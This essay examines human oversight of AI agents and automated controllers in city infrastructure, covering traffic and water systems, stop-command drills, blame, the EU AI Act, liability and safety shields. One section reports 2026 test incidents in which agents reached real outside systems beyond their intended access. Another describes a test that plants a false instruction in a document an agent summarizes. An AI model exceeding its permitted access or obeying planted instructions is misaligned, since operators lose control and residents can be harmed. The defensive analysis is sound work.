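Traffic signals are the most common test case for agents that control equipment. Han and colleagues describe LLMLight, in which a language model receives a text description of the traffic at a junction, reasons about it and picks the next green light. CoLLMLight puts an agent at each junction and lets neighboring agents exchange information. In iLLM-TSC, a reinforcement-learning program proposes each signal change and a language model approves or revises it. This moves the approval of actions from a person to a machine. The language model might catch errors, but like a human reviewer, it helps only if it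 improves more decisions than it makes worse.

All three learned or ran in traffic simulators. Simulation is a sensible place to start because bad decisions there don't delay real traffic, but a simulator includes only the problems its designers put in. Another system, LA-Light, uses a language model to coordinate conventional traffic tools and is designed with rare events in mind, such as failed sensors and approaching ambulances. An agent's broader knowledge should help most in these cases, but they are also the ones for which a simulator has the least real data.

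Other agents only advise. TrafficGPT analyses traffic data and leaves the final decision to human operators. GAIA helps power-grid dispatchers monitor the network, adjust it and restart it after a blackout. Another system, supervised by officials, sorts emergency calls and makes recommendations to dispatchers. Operators can prevent an action by rejecting the advice, but this safeguard is weaker if they approve advice without checking it.

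Han and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the field was at an early stage and that real deployments still needed meaningful human involvement. *Towards Spatio-Temporal Intelligence Systems in Urban Space*, an October 2026 review by Dong, Wang and colleagues, is more ambitious but still describes a future system. It proposes that an agent work on a "twin", a continually updated computer model of the city. In an inner loop, the agent retrieves the city's current state, makes a plan, tests it and revises it. In an outer loop, the city carries out the approved plan, observes the result and updates the twin. The review calls this a shared prototype that each field, such as traffic or flood response, would still have to adapt.

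Testing a plan on a digital twin is only as reliable as the twin, and simulated residents are a weak point. Dong and colleagues cite a study in which an outcome ranged from 23.2 to 93.9 percent depending on which language model simulated the same people. Other large simulations reproduced roughly what people do in a day but not how long they stay in a place. An agent that tested an evacuation plan on such a population could approve a plan that would fail in a real evacuation.

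Companies already sell agents to utilities. In Water Online's *Human-AI Integration Is Redefining Digital Water Management Operations*, the supplier Xylem Vue presents its agents as autonomous coordinators that interact with business systems, and says its design defines which critical decisions need human validation. Business systems hold records such as work orders and customer accounts, so an agent could do a lot of work at a water utility without controlling a valve. A documented case of a language-model agent running a city's pumps, breakers or traffic lights without human approval is hard to find.

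### Do city systems form their own goals?

*Beyond Automation* (2025), a paper from King Abdulaziz University in Jeddah, describes the emergence of "Agentic Urban AI", which sets, ranks and pursues its own objectives, and these may diverge from its original programming. For example, such a system might put climate resilience ahead of traffic flow without anyone telling it to. The paper presents two existing platforms as early signs.

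One example is City Brain, Hangzhou's traffic platform, which weighs competing priorities in real time and reroutes traffic for emergency vehicles. But making way for an ambulance requires no new goal. If engineers give an ambulance a weight of 500 and a car a weight of 1, the controller will hold up as many as 499 cars for the ambulance and then return to normal, all under the same objective. The paper itself says that people define City Brain's goals, and elsewhere uses the platform as an example of a system that adapts within predefined goals.

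The other is CityMind, an assistant that several municipalities use to answer residents, pass on information about services and handle routine administrative tasks. It converts requests in ordinary language into tasks using behavior trees, branching plans with fallbacks for steps that fail. It also adapts its "personas" to local culture and politics. That might change what residents hear from their city, which is a good reason to supervise it. But adapting a persona changes the assistant's tone rather than its goals, and the paper reports no case in which CityMind pursued an aim the municipality had not given it.

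Neither case includes evidence for the claim, such as a log of a system working towards an objective that appeared in neither its instructions nor its scoring. The paper calls the agency of both platforms partial and says that human-specified parameters still constrain them, which falls well short of its own definition. On this evidence, neither platform would meet the ISO definition of an autonomous system, which requires that a system can change its own goal.

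A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Every agent sets itself intermediate goals, such as freeing 30 cubic meters in the chamber before the rain, and a manager who fully agrees with the final goal may still object to an intermediate one. For example, an agent could block the drains uphill to achieve what the manager requested, even though the manager would have forbidden that method.

### When agents exceeded their instructions

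In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that agents they were testing had reached real systems, which no one had intended. *When AI goes rogue*, an October Planetizen column for urban planners by Tom Sanchez, reports such findings since July from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, a widely used AI platform, whose staff noticed the intrusion before OpenAI realized its agents were responsible. Anthropic found three such cases in 141,006 test runs. A Meta model altered a real website's database, and a Google model entered three outside systems, apparently treating them as part of the test.

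None of these agents was running a pump, a signal or a power line, so the incidents don't show that an agent has gained control of city equipment. They also can't be used to estimate how often agents would fail in city systems. Anthropic's three cases amount to a rate of one in 47,000 runs, but those runs tested the models' ability to attack computers. An agent that schedules pumps has much less reason to break into anything, but it might have far more access than a test model if a utility is careless.

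The people in charge of an AI agent can be wrong about what it can reach. Anthropic's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although the instructions told the model it was not. A water utility could be just as wrong about whether its office software can reach its pumps. OpenAI's agents got into another company's systems during an internal test, so even a utility that uses no agents has to watch for other people's. Ruwitch (2026), in *Recent AI 'escapes' are a warning*, reports that some experts consider such systems fundamentally unpredictable. If they are right, a utility can't rely on tests alone to predict what an agent will do, and what the agent can access matters even more.

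According to Sanchez, every test incident involved an agent with a goal, access that nobody knew it had, and too little oversight. Planning offices use assistants that are built on the same kinds of models and can now send email, edit files and fill in web forms. Sanchez expects the damage there will usually be a wrong email, an altered permit record or a public statement that nobody approved. These failures are less serious than a flooded underpass, but each one reduces residents' trust in their city.

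Honolulu already requires applicants for most residential projects to run their plans through an AI checking tool before they apply for a permit. Sanchez considers this a smart use of AI, though it puts software between residents and their permits. Residents seem wary of going much further. In research by PayIt, which sells payment software to governments, nearly 90 percent said local governments should always disclose their use of AI, and only 32 percent would let an AI agent handle government services.

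### Stopping work that is already under way

Switching off an AI agent may leave much of its work running. When an operator switches off a pump controller, by contrast, its commands end, and the pump stops or a backup float switch takes over.

Suppose the manager gives the underpass instruction at 10 p.m. At 10:45 the forecast changes to show the storm missing the city, so the manager tells the agent to stop.

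| What the agent has arranged | State at 10:45 | What is needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower start level for the pump | Already in effect | Restore the old level |
| Road closure at midnight | Waiting in the road-sign system | Delete the waiting command |
| Traffic diversion | Passed to a second agent | Stop that agent and whatever it has started |
| Mobile pump | Contractor has the email | Send a cancellation |

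If the stop command reaches only the first agent, the road will still close at midnight, even though the storm never came. The second agent may also have delegated work to others. When one agent hands tasks to three others and each of those hands tasks to three more, 13 agents are at work. If a stop command has a 99 percent chance of reaching each agent, independently of the rest, the chance that it misses at least one is about 12 percent (1 − 0.99¹³).

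*A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, a November 2026 guest column in the water industry publication Water Online by the behavioral scientist Gleb Tsipursky, begins with the example of Charlotte Water in North Carolina. The utility's director, Angela Charles, had described employees who worried about AI while managers looked for useful applications, and the utility had involved staff in writing a framework for its use. Tsipursky argues that the framework should next be tested in operation, because a policy can give staff the right to stop an agent without anyone having checked that the stop works.

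Three weeks later, Tsipursky (2026) set out such a test for network operators in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*. An employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes, including a queued message to a supplier and a queued account update, then withdraws permission halfway through. Tsipursky does not accept a green light on a dashboard as proof that the agent has stopped, so somebody independently checks that the queued actions never happened, the agent's credentials no longer work, the tasks it delegated have ended and the logs recorded all this.

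A water utility could run the same drill with a simulated valve in place of the account. Tsipursky also wants the agent's credentials to expire at a set time and any delegated task to inherit the same limits. An agent that misses a stop command would then still lose its access when its credentials expire. But expiry would not stop the road closure if the sign system accepted the command at 10:15 and needs no further permission at midnight. The sign system would have to check again, just before acting, that the permission was still valid.

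A second test checks whether an agent follows instructions from the wrong people. Someone places a false instruction in a document that the agent has to summarize, and the agent should treat it as information, not as an order. Conventional controllers hardly have this problem because devices such as float switches don't read text. Han and colleagues warn that a malicious instruction in a routine-looking document, such as a fake outage notice, could go unnoticed until a storm or an overload triggers it. By then, the person who gave the agent its original task may no longer be on duty.

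Even a stop that reaches everything can leave equipment unsafe if it comes at the wrong moment. If the agent had switched the underpass pump to manual control to empty the chamber, and the manager stopped the agent before it switched the pump back, the pump would not start by itself when the water next rose. The drill therefore also needs to check whether the equipment has returned to a state in which it can safely run without the agent, a check that Tsipursky's list leaves out.

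## Who answers to residents, and what does the law require?

If an AI agent closes a road for a storm that never comes, a city official usually has to explain the closure to residents. Officials may be running fewer of the systems they have to explain. *What If AI Systems Self-Operate Our Cities?* (2026), by Leandry Jieutsa of the University of Montreal, reports on interviews in which eleven Quebec city managers responded to scenarios. Jieutsa sees a drift towards "self-operating governance", in which officials supervise software instead of running services themselves.

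In scenario interviews, people react to an imagined future. Their answers can show what managers expect or fear, but not how many decisions software already makes. Eleven managers are also a small sample for a province with 1,123 municipalities.

### What Quebec's officials describe

A related study, Jieutsa's *The status quo* (March 2026), has more evidence about current practice. Jieutsa searched 77 publications from 2020 to 2025, including municipal records, company reports and news articles, for AI tools in use, and interviewed 13 people involved in deploying or governing AI for 30 to 60 minutes each. Six were elected officials, and the others managed technology, planning or municipal administration.

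The officials often said they were short of staff. One reported that requests from residents had risen by nearly 400 percent, while the number of employees had not grown for five years. Another called AI "the employee you don't need to hire".

Jieutsa argues that algorithms now shape decisions before officials make them, by defining categories, ranking priorities and predicting risks. For example, software that detects potholes in photos from city vehicles influences which defects staff consider repairing. Administration then tends to become "algorithmic supervision", in which staff monitor and adjust automated systems instead of debating what the systems should achieve.

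There is little evidence for that last step. Most of the tools in the study answer questions, draft text, detect defects or forecast failures, and people act on the results. The clearest exception is Niosense, which uses GPS data to adjust the timing of traffic lights. One official said AI supports employees but does not replace them, and none of the officials Jieutsa quotes describes supervising a machine that acts alone. Jieutsa found AI tools in 172 municipalities, about 15 percent of the total, and more advanced ones in only about 32. The interviews also did not include residents or the staff of towns that do not use AI.

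The study's evidence that municipalities depend on outsiders is stronger. Companies develop the tools and train officials to use them, and one official recalled being "hooked" at a training session. Nonprofits serve as an outside innovation department for towns without their own experts. Such a town can still refuse a product, but it will probably accept the supplier's definition of the problem.

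In *Cities’ Organizational Superpower*, Monge (2026) draws on doctoral research to argue that the parts of government that both plan and run services have an advantage in governing technology. If so, a department that leaves running a service to a supplier may slowly lose the knowledge it needs to supervise that supplier.

### Is autonomy a zero-sum game?

Federico Cugurullo, who studies AI in cities, writes in The Conversation that older smart-city systems measure what happens, such as how many people are using a subway. Newer AI also interprets events, for example by predicting where crimes will occur, although he adds that it has no grasp of right and wrong. He stresses that people are choosing to hand decisions over to machines, and that the machines are not escaping control. He calls autonomy "a zero sum game", so giving machines more of it leaves people with less.

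Hespanhol, de Lange and Verhoeff (2026), in *Civic Urban AI*, say residents face a "triple actionability gap", in which others make decisions about them, turn their lives into data without their consent and leave them out of the debate.

Much of a city's automated equipment took no decisions away from residents, so the zero-sum claim is wrong about it if taken literally. A protective relay, for example, cuts off a faulty power line within a tenth of a second, which is too fast for anyone to have made that decision. Residents didn't approve individual signal changes when police officers directed traffic by hand, either, but an officer could see someone waiting with a stroller, and that person could shout at the officer. Automation removes this small influence, and residents get it back only if they have a say in the settings or someone acts on their complaints.

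The claim also does not distinguish between groups of people. When software replaces a dispatcher's judgment, power may pass to the council that sets the rules or to the company that wrote the software. Residents may gain if power passes to the council, because they elect it. If the company decides what the software optimizes and keeps the method secret, Cugurullo's conclusion holds even though the software has no will of its own.

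### Can automation make officials more accountable?

Goldsmith and Yang (2026) argue in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* that AI redistributes officials' discretion, their freedom to choose between courses of action. Software takes over routine decisions, which leaves officials more time and better data for the complicated ones. Managers can monitor the work more closely, and residents can get information more easily. On this view, a city can increase both discretion and accountability.

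The paper is conceptual and its cases are illustrations, so it explains how this could happen but doesn't measure how often it does. Its examples also come largely from office work. It cites an OECD finding that 67 percent of member countries use AI to improve services, mainly through chatbots, document processing and forecasts.

The argument could still apply to city equipment. If traffic signals adjust themselves, an engineer has more time to study dangerous junctions, provided the city still employs the engineer. The Quebec official instead valued AI as a way to avoid hiring another employee.

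Automation can also force a city to write its rules down. A police officer directing traffic may make one street wait longer than another without stating a reason, but a conventional signal controller has to be programmed with a number for the wait. Anyone can look up the water level at which the Maeslant Barrier closes and argue that it should be higher. A neural network may contain no such number, though a city could publish how the network behaves in a set of test cases.

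Records show less about human oversight than they seem to. Goldsmith and Yang cite a 2007 study of Dutch subsidy decisions, in which a computer system recorded what social workers decided but not how much discretion they had used. Similarly, a control-room log may record that an operator accepted a recommendation without showing whether the operator thought about it.

Goldsmith and Yang themselves name fragmented responsibility as one of the risks of AI. A single failure can illustrate it.

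### One weak hydrant

Suppose a city's water utility uses a machine-learning controller that lowers water pressure at night to reduce leaks. One night it lets the pressure in a district fall from 60 to 25 psi. The contract sets a minimum of 20, so no alarm goes off. An apartment building there catches fire. The flow from a hydrant varies roughly with the square root of the pressure, so firefighters get about 35 percent less water than usual, and the fire spreads next door.

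| Party | What it decided | When | Its likely defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council | To cut leakage by 15 percent | Two years earlier | It set an aim and left the pressure to experts |
| Water department | To buy the software and accept a minimum of 20 psi | One year earlier | The minimum is a common standard |
| Operator on duty | To leave the controller running | That night | The pressure was within its limits |
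| Vendor | To make the controller use all the room it is allowed | Before delivery | The city chose the limit |

Each defense is true. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a public decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible.

The water department has the weakest case because it had a year to ask the fire service what pressure the hydrants needed, while the operator had only minutes and no reason to suspect trouble. The vendor would deserve more of the blame if it knew its controller would hold the pressure near the minimum and didn't tell the city. The council could fairly claim ignorance after the first fire, but not after a second.

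Who must answer for the fire is also a separate question from who must pay for it. New European product-liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products sold after December 9, 2026. A resident whose home burned would have to prove that the vendor's product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the vendor was careless. A court could order the vendor to disclose evidence. But this controller did what the contract allowed, so a court might well find no defect, and the resident would then have to pursue the city.

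Some laws limit liability for the kinds of decisions that matter most in an automated system. California, for example, generally shields a public body from liability for a dangerous road design if officials approved the design beforehand on reasonable grounds. The public body can lose this protection if conditions change and it knows about the danger. A similar rule for control settings would give officials some freedom to make difficult trade-offs, but would not let them ignore the results.

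Residents want an explanation as well as compensation, and the council is the only party they can vote out. The council can explain what happened only if the contract entitles the city to the controller's records. Open North (2025), a Canadian nonprofit, warns in a guide for Quebec that municipalities may lack the technical resources, in-house capacity or governance frameworks to assess the effects of AI.

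### The moral crumple zone

In a case like this, the operator is easy to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who introduced the term "moral crumple zone", argued in a 2019 article that the nearest human in a highly automated system may take the blame for a failure despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's cases included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, after which much of the criticism fell on the plant's operators and the plane's pilots.

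In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

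The board concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road while distracted by a phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Vasquez could have steered or braked, so she had more than minimal control. Elish's argument still applies to how the blame was divided. Uber chose to rely on one person to watch an automated car for hours, a task people are known to do badly, and only that person faced criminal punishment.

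Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognize a colleague and never applies the emergency brake. The driver gets no warning, and there is no record showing whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They argue that responsibility should stay with those who design, manufacture and deploy such equipment. That seems right when the worker could not have noticed the fault, but it would go too far if it excused a worker who saw the danger and had time to brake.

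Removing the human operator can make responsibility clearer. When robotaxis blocked San Francisco's streets during the December 2025 blackout, there was no driver to blame, so the mayor called Waymo's co-chief executive and city supervisors questioned the company. Having an operator who watches but can do little may therefore be worse for residents than having none, because the company can blame the operator.

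### What Europe's AI Act will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which the Union adopted in 2024, is the most detailed legal duty of human oversight that bears on city systems. It covers systems that the law classes as high-risk, and it is addressed mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to

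- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system in a safe state.

The deployer, such as a city or utility, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. Providers must report serious incidents, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

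Article 14 therefore requires timely intervention, but it doesn't require a person to approve each action. A check by two people is compulsory only for certain systems that identify individuals by their faces or other physical features. The article can require a vendor to install a stop button, but the city still has to find someone who will notice when to use it. The duties to keep logs and report incidents support later review.

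### Which city systems count as high-risk?

The high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not include sewers, flood barriers or metros. European law deals with AI in trains and cars mostly through separate product rules.

Most of the older machines in a city fall outside the EU AI Act. Its explanatory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, such as a float-switch pump, a fixed-time traffic signal and probably the Maeslant Barrier's computer, whose errors could flood a city. The Act regulates a kind of technology, so a machine does not fall under Article 14's human oversight requirement just because its actions are important.

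The meaning of "safety component" matters most for newer systems, and the European Union narrowed it this year. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, states that an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system meant only to optimize performance, make a service more efficient or automate it has no safety function.

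A vendor could therefore argue that its signal optimizer is meant only to reduce delay, and the pressure controller in the hydrant example only to reduce leaks. The Act's original text lists water pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component. Article 14 might then require human oversight of an AI that monitors the pressure but not of the one that lowers it.

A regulator could reply that a pressure controller endangers people if it malfunctions, and the 2024 definition treated that danger as a separate reason to call something a safety component. That reply would not fit the hydrant example well, because nothing malfunctioned. Ståhl and Romani fear that any further narrowing of the definition could exclude systems such as AI-supported braking.

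Residents have fewer rights over critical infrastructure systems than over other high-risk systems. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires public bodies to assess the effects of many high-risk systems on fundamental rights and gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that affect them, but it exempts critical infrastructure from both provisions. Providers register infrastructure systems with national authorities instead of in the EU's public database. This secrecy can protect a power grid from attackers, but it may also leave residents with no way to find out that a high-risk system controls infrastructure on their street.

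### The date has moved

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them until December 2, 2027 for infrastructure and the other listed uses, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). For AI built into regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028.

Under the 2024 text, a high-risk system already on the market before the start date is covered only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A traffic controller that a city buys next year could therefore run for more than two years without being subject to these duties.

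The EU gave missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the corresponding part of the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Without a standard for human oversight, a vendor has to judge for itself whether its override is good enough.

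Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes to the Act more cosmetic than real and argues that they mainly gave the EU more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, while Ståhl and Romani worry that it now protects workers too little. Either way, a city that wants an override, logs and trained supervisors before December 2027 has to write them into its contracts.

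### Why data-protection law rarely reaches a pump

European data-protection law restricted automated decisions long before the AI Act. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorizes. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, people can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

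A pump processes a water level, which is not personal data. A traffic signal may use camera images of people, but it gives a green light to everyone at the junction and makes no decision about a particular person. An extra 30 seconds at a crossing is also far from the legal or similarly significant effect that Article 22 of the GDPR requires. If 2,000 people a day wait that long, they lose almost 17 hours in total, but their combined loss does not count under Article 22.

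Article 22 could apply when a machine makes a decision about a particular person. It could cover a camera in Europe that automatically fined a driver, as happened to the taxi driver in Hangzhou, although a national law might authorize the fine. It could also cover software that cuts off one household's electricity because of its payment record. Relays that disconnect a whole district to save the grid do far more harm, but they don't make decisions about particular people.

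In 2023 the EU's highest court interpreted "decision" broadly, ruling that a credit agency's automated score can itself be a decision if a lender relies heavily on it when granting or refusing a loan. So a company can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee pass on the automated result. People affected by traffic signal timings have no comparable protection when human review of those timings is only nominal.

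### Advice for utilities and cities

Cybersecurity agencies have addressed utilities more directly. In December 2025 the American agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes. The principles cover AI agents as well as other machine learning.

The agencies advise operators to define who is responsible for AI, keep people involved in critical decisions and make sure the process can continue safely if the AI fails. They consider language models almost certainly unsuitable for making safety decisions about such equipment. They also want vendors to disclose where their products contain AI, since a utility can't supervise an agent if it doesn't know that a software update added one.

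This advice comes closer than the AI Act to requiring a person to approve actions, but it is not binding. It also can't apply to every action, since waiting for an operator to approve a relay's trip would only delay it.

The most recent international advice for cities is a toolbox that two UN bodies, the International Telecommunication Union and UN-Habitat, launched in Barcelona on November 4, 2026. MoveTheNeedle.news' *UN smart city AI toolbox puts people in charge of public decisions* (2026) reports that cities following it should define the public problem before choosing a technology, identify who might benefit or be harmed, and assign responsibility throughout a project.

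The toolbox sorts uses by risk. Drafting and transcription need only light safeguards, while operating critical infrastructure needs the strictest, such as independent review, a human-rights impact assessment and mandatory consultation with the people affected. Unlike the EU's revised definition, the strictest category doesn't seem to depend on whether the vendor calls its product a safety component. It would probably include the pressure controller, and consultation would have given the fire service a chance to object to 20 psi.

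According to the news report, an official has meaningful control when they understand the system well enough to question it, have enough time to do so and have the authority to depart from its output. A traffic controller, for example, could supervise adaptive signals and intervene when necessary. Residents' complaints should reach someone with the power to act.

The report's example of a successful review is Amsterdam's test of software that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city had adjusted the training data after early tests revealed bias. In a pilot between June and August 2023, the software wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch applicants, and the city shelved it that November. The city detected this bias by comparing errors between groups. A city could similarly compare pedestrian waiting times at crossings between neighborhoods,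 but it would first have to record them.

| Law or guidance | Goal-setting | Action approval | Timely intervention | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (binding from December 2, 2027) | Provider states the purpose and manages risks | Not for infrastructure | Required: override and safe stop | Logs and incident reports |
| GDPR, Article 22 (binding, rarely applicable) | Not covered | A person must take part, unless an exception applies | Not covered | Affected people can often contest the decision |
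| Cybersecurity agencies' principles (advisory) | Defined roles and uses | Advised for critical decisions | Advised, with a safe fallback | Advised |
| UN toolbox (advisory) | Advised, with consultation for serious risks | Depends on the task | Depends on the task | Advised, including complaints |

A city may struggle to follow any of this advice because consultation and independent review require money and staff. School of Cities' *Building AI Governance in Municipalities from the Ground Up* (2026) argues that debates about AI governance emphasize national and international frameworks and overlook the local level. It describes cities filling the gap by building their own expertise or working with universities and civil society.

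### Would a standard of reasonableness help?

When no specific rule covers someone's conduct, courts have long compared it with what a reasonable person would have done. In one of the founding cases, *Blyth v. Birmingham Waterworks* (1856), a plug on a city water main failed in an exceptionally hard frost and flooded a house. The court found that the water company had not been negligent, because it had prepared for ordinary frosts.

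In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put the test into a formula while deciding whether a barge owner should have kept an attendant on board. The barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk with nobody there to raise the alarm. Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss it would cause.

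To apply the formula to the weak hydrant, assume that low pressure makes a serious fire worse once in 200 years, at a cost of $10 million, and that either of two precautions would prevent this. The expected loss is $50,000 a year. Paying someone to watch the pressure around the clock might cost $400,000 a year, so the formula would not require it. Raising the minimum pressure to 40 psi might cost $30,000 a year in extra leaks, so the city would be negligent if it didn't. On these invented figures, the reasonable precaution is a higher minimum rather than human monitoring. If the true probability were once in 400 years, the expected loss would be $25,000 a year and the formula would require neither.

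Mushkani (2025), in *Urban AI Governance Must Embed Legal Reasonableness for Democratic and Sustainable Cities*, proposes building a standard of legal reasonableness into municipal AI through an "Urban Reasonableness Layer". Residents would first deliberate for several months about what counts as reasonable. When an AI system proposed an action, one part of the layer would interpret the request and another would find the relevant bylaws, precedents and standards that residents had agreed. A third would test the action against these and issue a penalty if it deviated from them, and a fourth would use the penalties to adjust the system's future behavior. If a flood-response agent proposed sending traffic through disadvantaged neighborhoods, the layer would flag the unequal burden and make the agent revise its plan until it met the agreed measures of fairness.

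The proposal's main attraction is that residents would help set goals, which the AI Act doesn't provide for. Mushkani also wants cities to track how often citizens successfully override a decision, and to start with low autonomy in a single field, such as traffic routing.

Mushkani discussed the layer with experts in five sessions but has not built it. The layer would have to assess reasonableness before the event, using only the information it received, whereas a court does so afterwards, when the harm is known and both sides can present evidence. Somebody would also have to check the software that makes the assessment. Penalties do not reliably keep software within limits either, as the low-pressure violations in Wen and colleagues' simulated water network showed. For hydrants, a city would need a minimum pressure that the software cannot go below, even if the layer classifies a lower pressure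 as reasonable.

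## What keeps people in control when they do not approve each action?

People can set an operating limit once, such as a minimum hydrant pressure, and have a device outside the controller enforce it on every action. Cities can also test a system before it runs, keep a person available while it runs, and examine it afterwards. Each of these measures restores part of the control people gave up when they stopped approving each action, but each can fail.

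### Limits outside the controller

Nearly every driver relies on an operating limit at traffic lights. MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), a guide to signals in the Kansas City region, explains that every signalized junction has a conflict monitor, a device separate from the signal controller. If the monitor detects an unsafe condition, such as green lights for two conflicting movements, it overrides the controller and makes all the signals flash. In Texas they should all flash red, according to TxDOT's *Flashing Operation*, so drivers have to stop and take turns.

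The monitor enforces a goal that engineers set, whatever the controller calculates. A city can therefore try new timing software without risking conflicting green lights. But the monitor covers only the dangers its designers anticipated. It does not react, for example, when a pedestrian waits ten minutes.

A power grid needs a more elaborate limit, because an action that is harmless in the morning can overload a line in the evening. *Power System CBFs* (2026) proposes a filter that changes a controller's commands as little as possible while keeping the grid within its limits. Engineers prove beforehand that the filter works, but the proof covers only a defined class of disturbances.

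Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a similar safeguard, called a "shield", on a simulated grid. The shield calculates the effect of each proposed action one step ahead and, if a line would exceed its limit, replaces the action with doing nothing. Malik disconnected a line and measured how long each controller kept the grid running, up to 200 steps.

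| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line load | Actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned controller with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

In these averages from 20 runs, the shield helped a great deal, but lines still overloaded. Malik describes the limit as one that always holds, but it could not hold here, presumably because blocking a bad action leaves an existing overload in place. The best result came from a better controller that rarely needed blocking. The test also favored the shield because the shield made its predictions with the same simulator that stood in for the grid.

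A safeguard is of little use if it fails together with the controller. *Physical AI* (2026) says that a shared fault in power, memory or the estimate of the system's state can disable both the safeguard and the controller. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds that a safety filter can repeat the controller's mistake if both use the same corrupted camera images. An emergency cut-off at a sewage lift station therefore needs its own level gauge, and preferably its own power supply.

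### Simulation and proof

Simulation lets people see what a goal leads to before it takes effect, so they can correct the goal. However, it tests only examples. If a controller completes n independent runs without a failure, an engineer can be 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than about 3/n of such runs. At that confidence, the engineer needs about 300 clean runs to show a failure rate below 1 percent and about 30,000 to show one below 1 in 10,000. These rates apply only to conditions like the simulated ones.

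In formal verification, engineers describe a system in a mathematical language, and a computer checks whether a statement about the system holds in every situation the description allows. The Maeslant Barrier is a good test of the method because its software is complicated and a mistake in it could flood Rotterdam.

Beers and colleagues modeled the program that fills the docks, opens their doors, and floats and sinks the gates. They did not check the separate program that decides to close the barrier at 3.00 meters. Rijkswaterstaat plans to replace the barrier's software and wanted a complete, correct description of what the new version must do.

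The existing design document contains 15,000 lines of low-level code, and nobody had ever formally checked it. The team turned it into about 5,000 lines of mCRL2, a language for describing systems whose parts act at the same time. The model has roughly 500 trillion possible states. Examining them all at a million per second would take 16 years, so the team's tools first simplified the problem. Each check then took at most 40 minutes on a computer with 1.5 terabytes of memory.

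The team checked 40 statements. One was that the step of opening a dock door ends only when at least two switches indicate that the door is open. Thirty-six statements were true as written, and three became true after rewording. Experts on the barrier had deliberately made one of those three wrong to test the method, which detected the error. The last statement was false and came from an outdated specification.

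Writing the model also exposed a fault in the design document. When some pumps malfunction, the design allows more pumps to run than the electricity supply can support.

The results depend on several simplifications.

| Simplification in the model | What the checks could miss |
|---|---|
| Water levels take only a few representative values | A fault at a level in between |
| Only some combinations of pumps and valves fail | A fault in another combination |
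| One value replaces calculations from many sensors | An error in those calculations |
| Single actions replace precisely timed signals | An error in timing |
| Commands arrive only in a logical order | A harmful order that the design document permits |
| The model omits messages to operators | A fault that staff never hear about |

The limit on failures is understandable, since 20 pumps and valves that can each work or fail have more than a million possible combinations of states. Leaving out messages matters most for human oversight, because the model includes the barrier's manual modes but cannot show that staff would get the warning to use one.

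Programmers must also write software that matches the model. Beers and colleagues recall that the barrier's decision software had a mathematical specification too, and that researchers later found discrepancies between that specification and part of the code. Outsiders can read the statements the team checked, but they cannot repeat the checks because Rijkswaterstaat keeps the new model secret for national security reasons.

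*A formal specification of the desired software behaviour of the Princess Marijke lock complex* (2025) applies the same method to another Dutch waterway structure. Beers and colleagues consider a lack of education the biggest obstacle to wider use, because few barrier experts and programmers know how to write such models.

### Comparing settings across owners

A proof about one owner's machine does not cover how it interacts with a neighbor's machine. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) notes that grid operators may be unable to verify every new controller and that manufacturers may refuse to share their algorithms.

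A joint audit of settings needs much less information. For each device, the owners could list what triggers it, how long it waits, what it does and who can return it to normal. In Virginia, these lists would have been enough to compare the power line's reconnection times with the data centers' counters of voltage dips.

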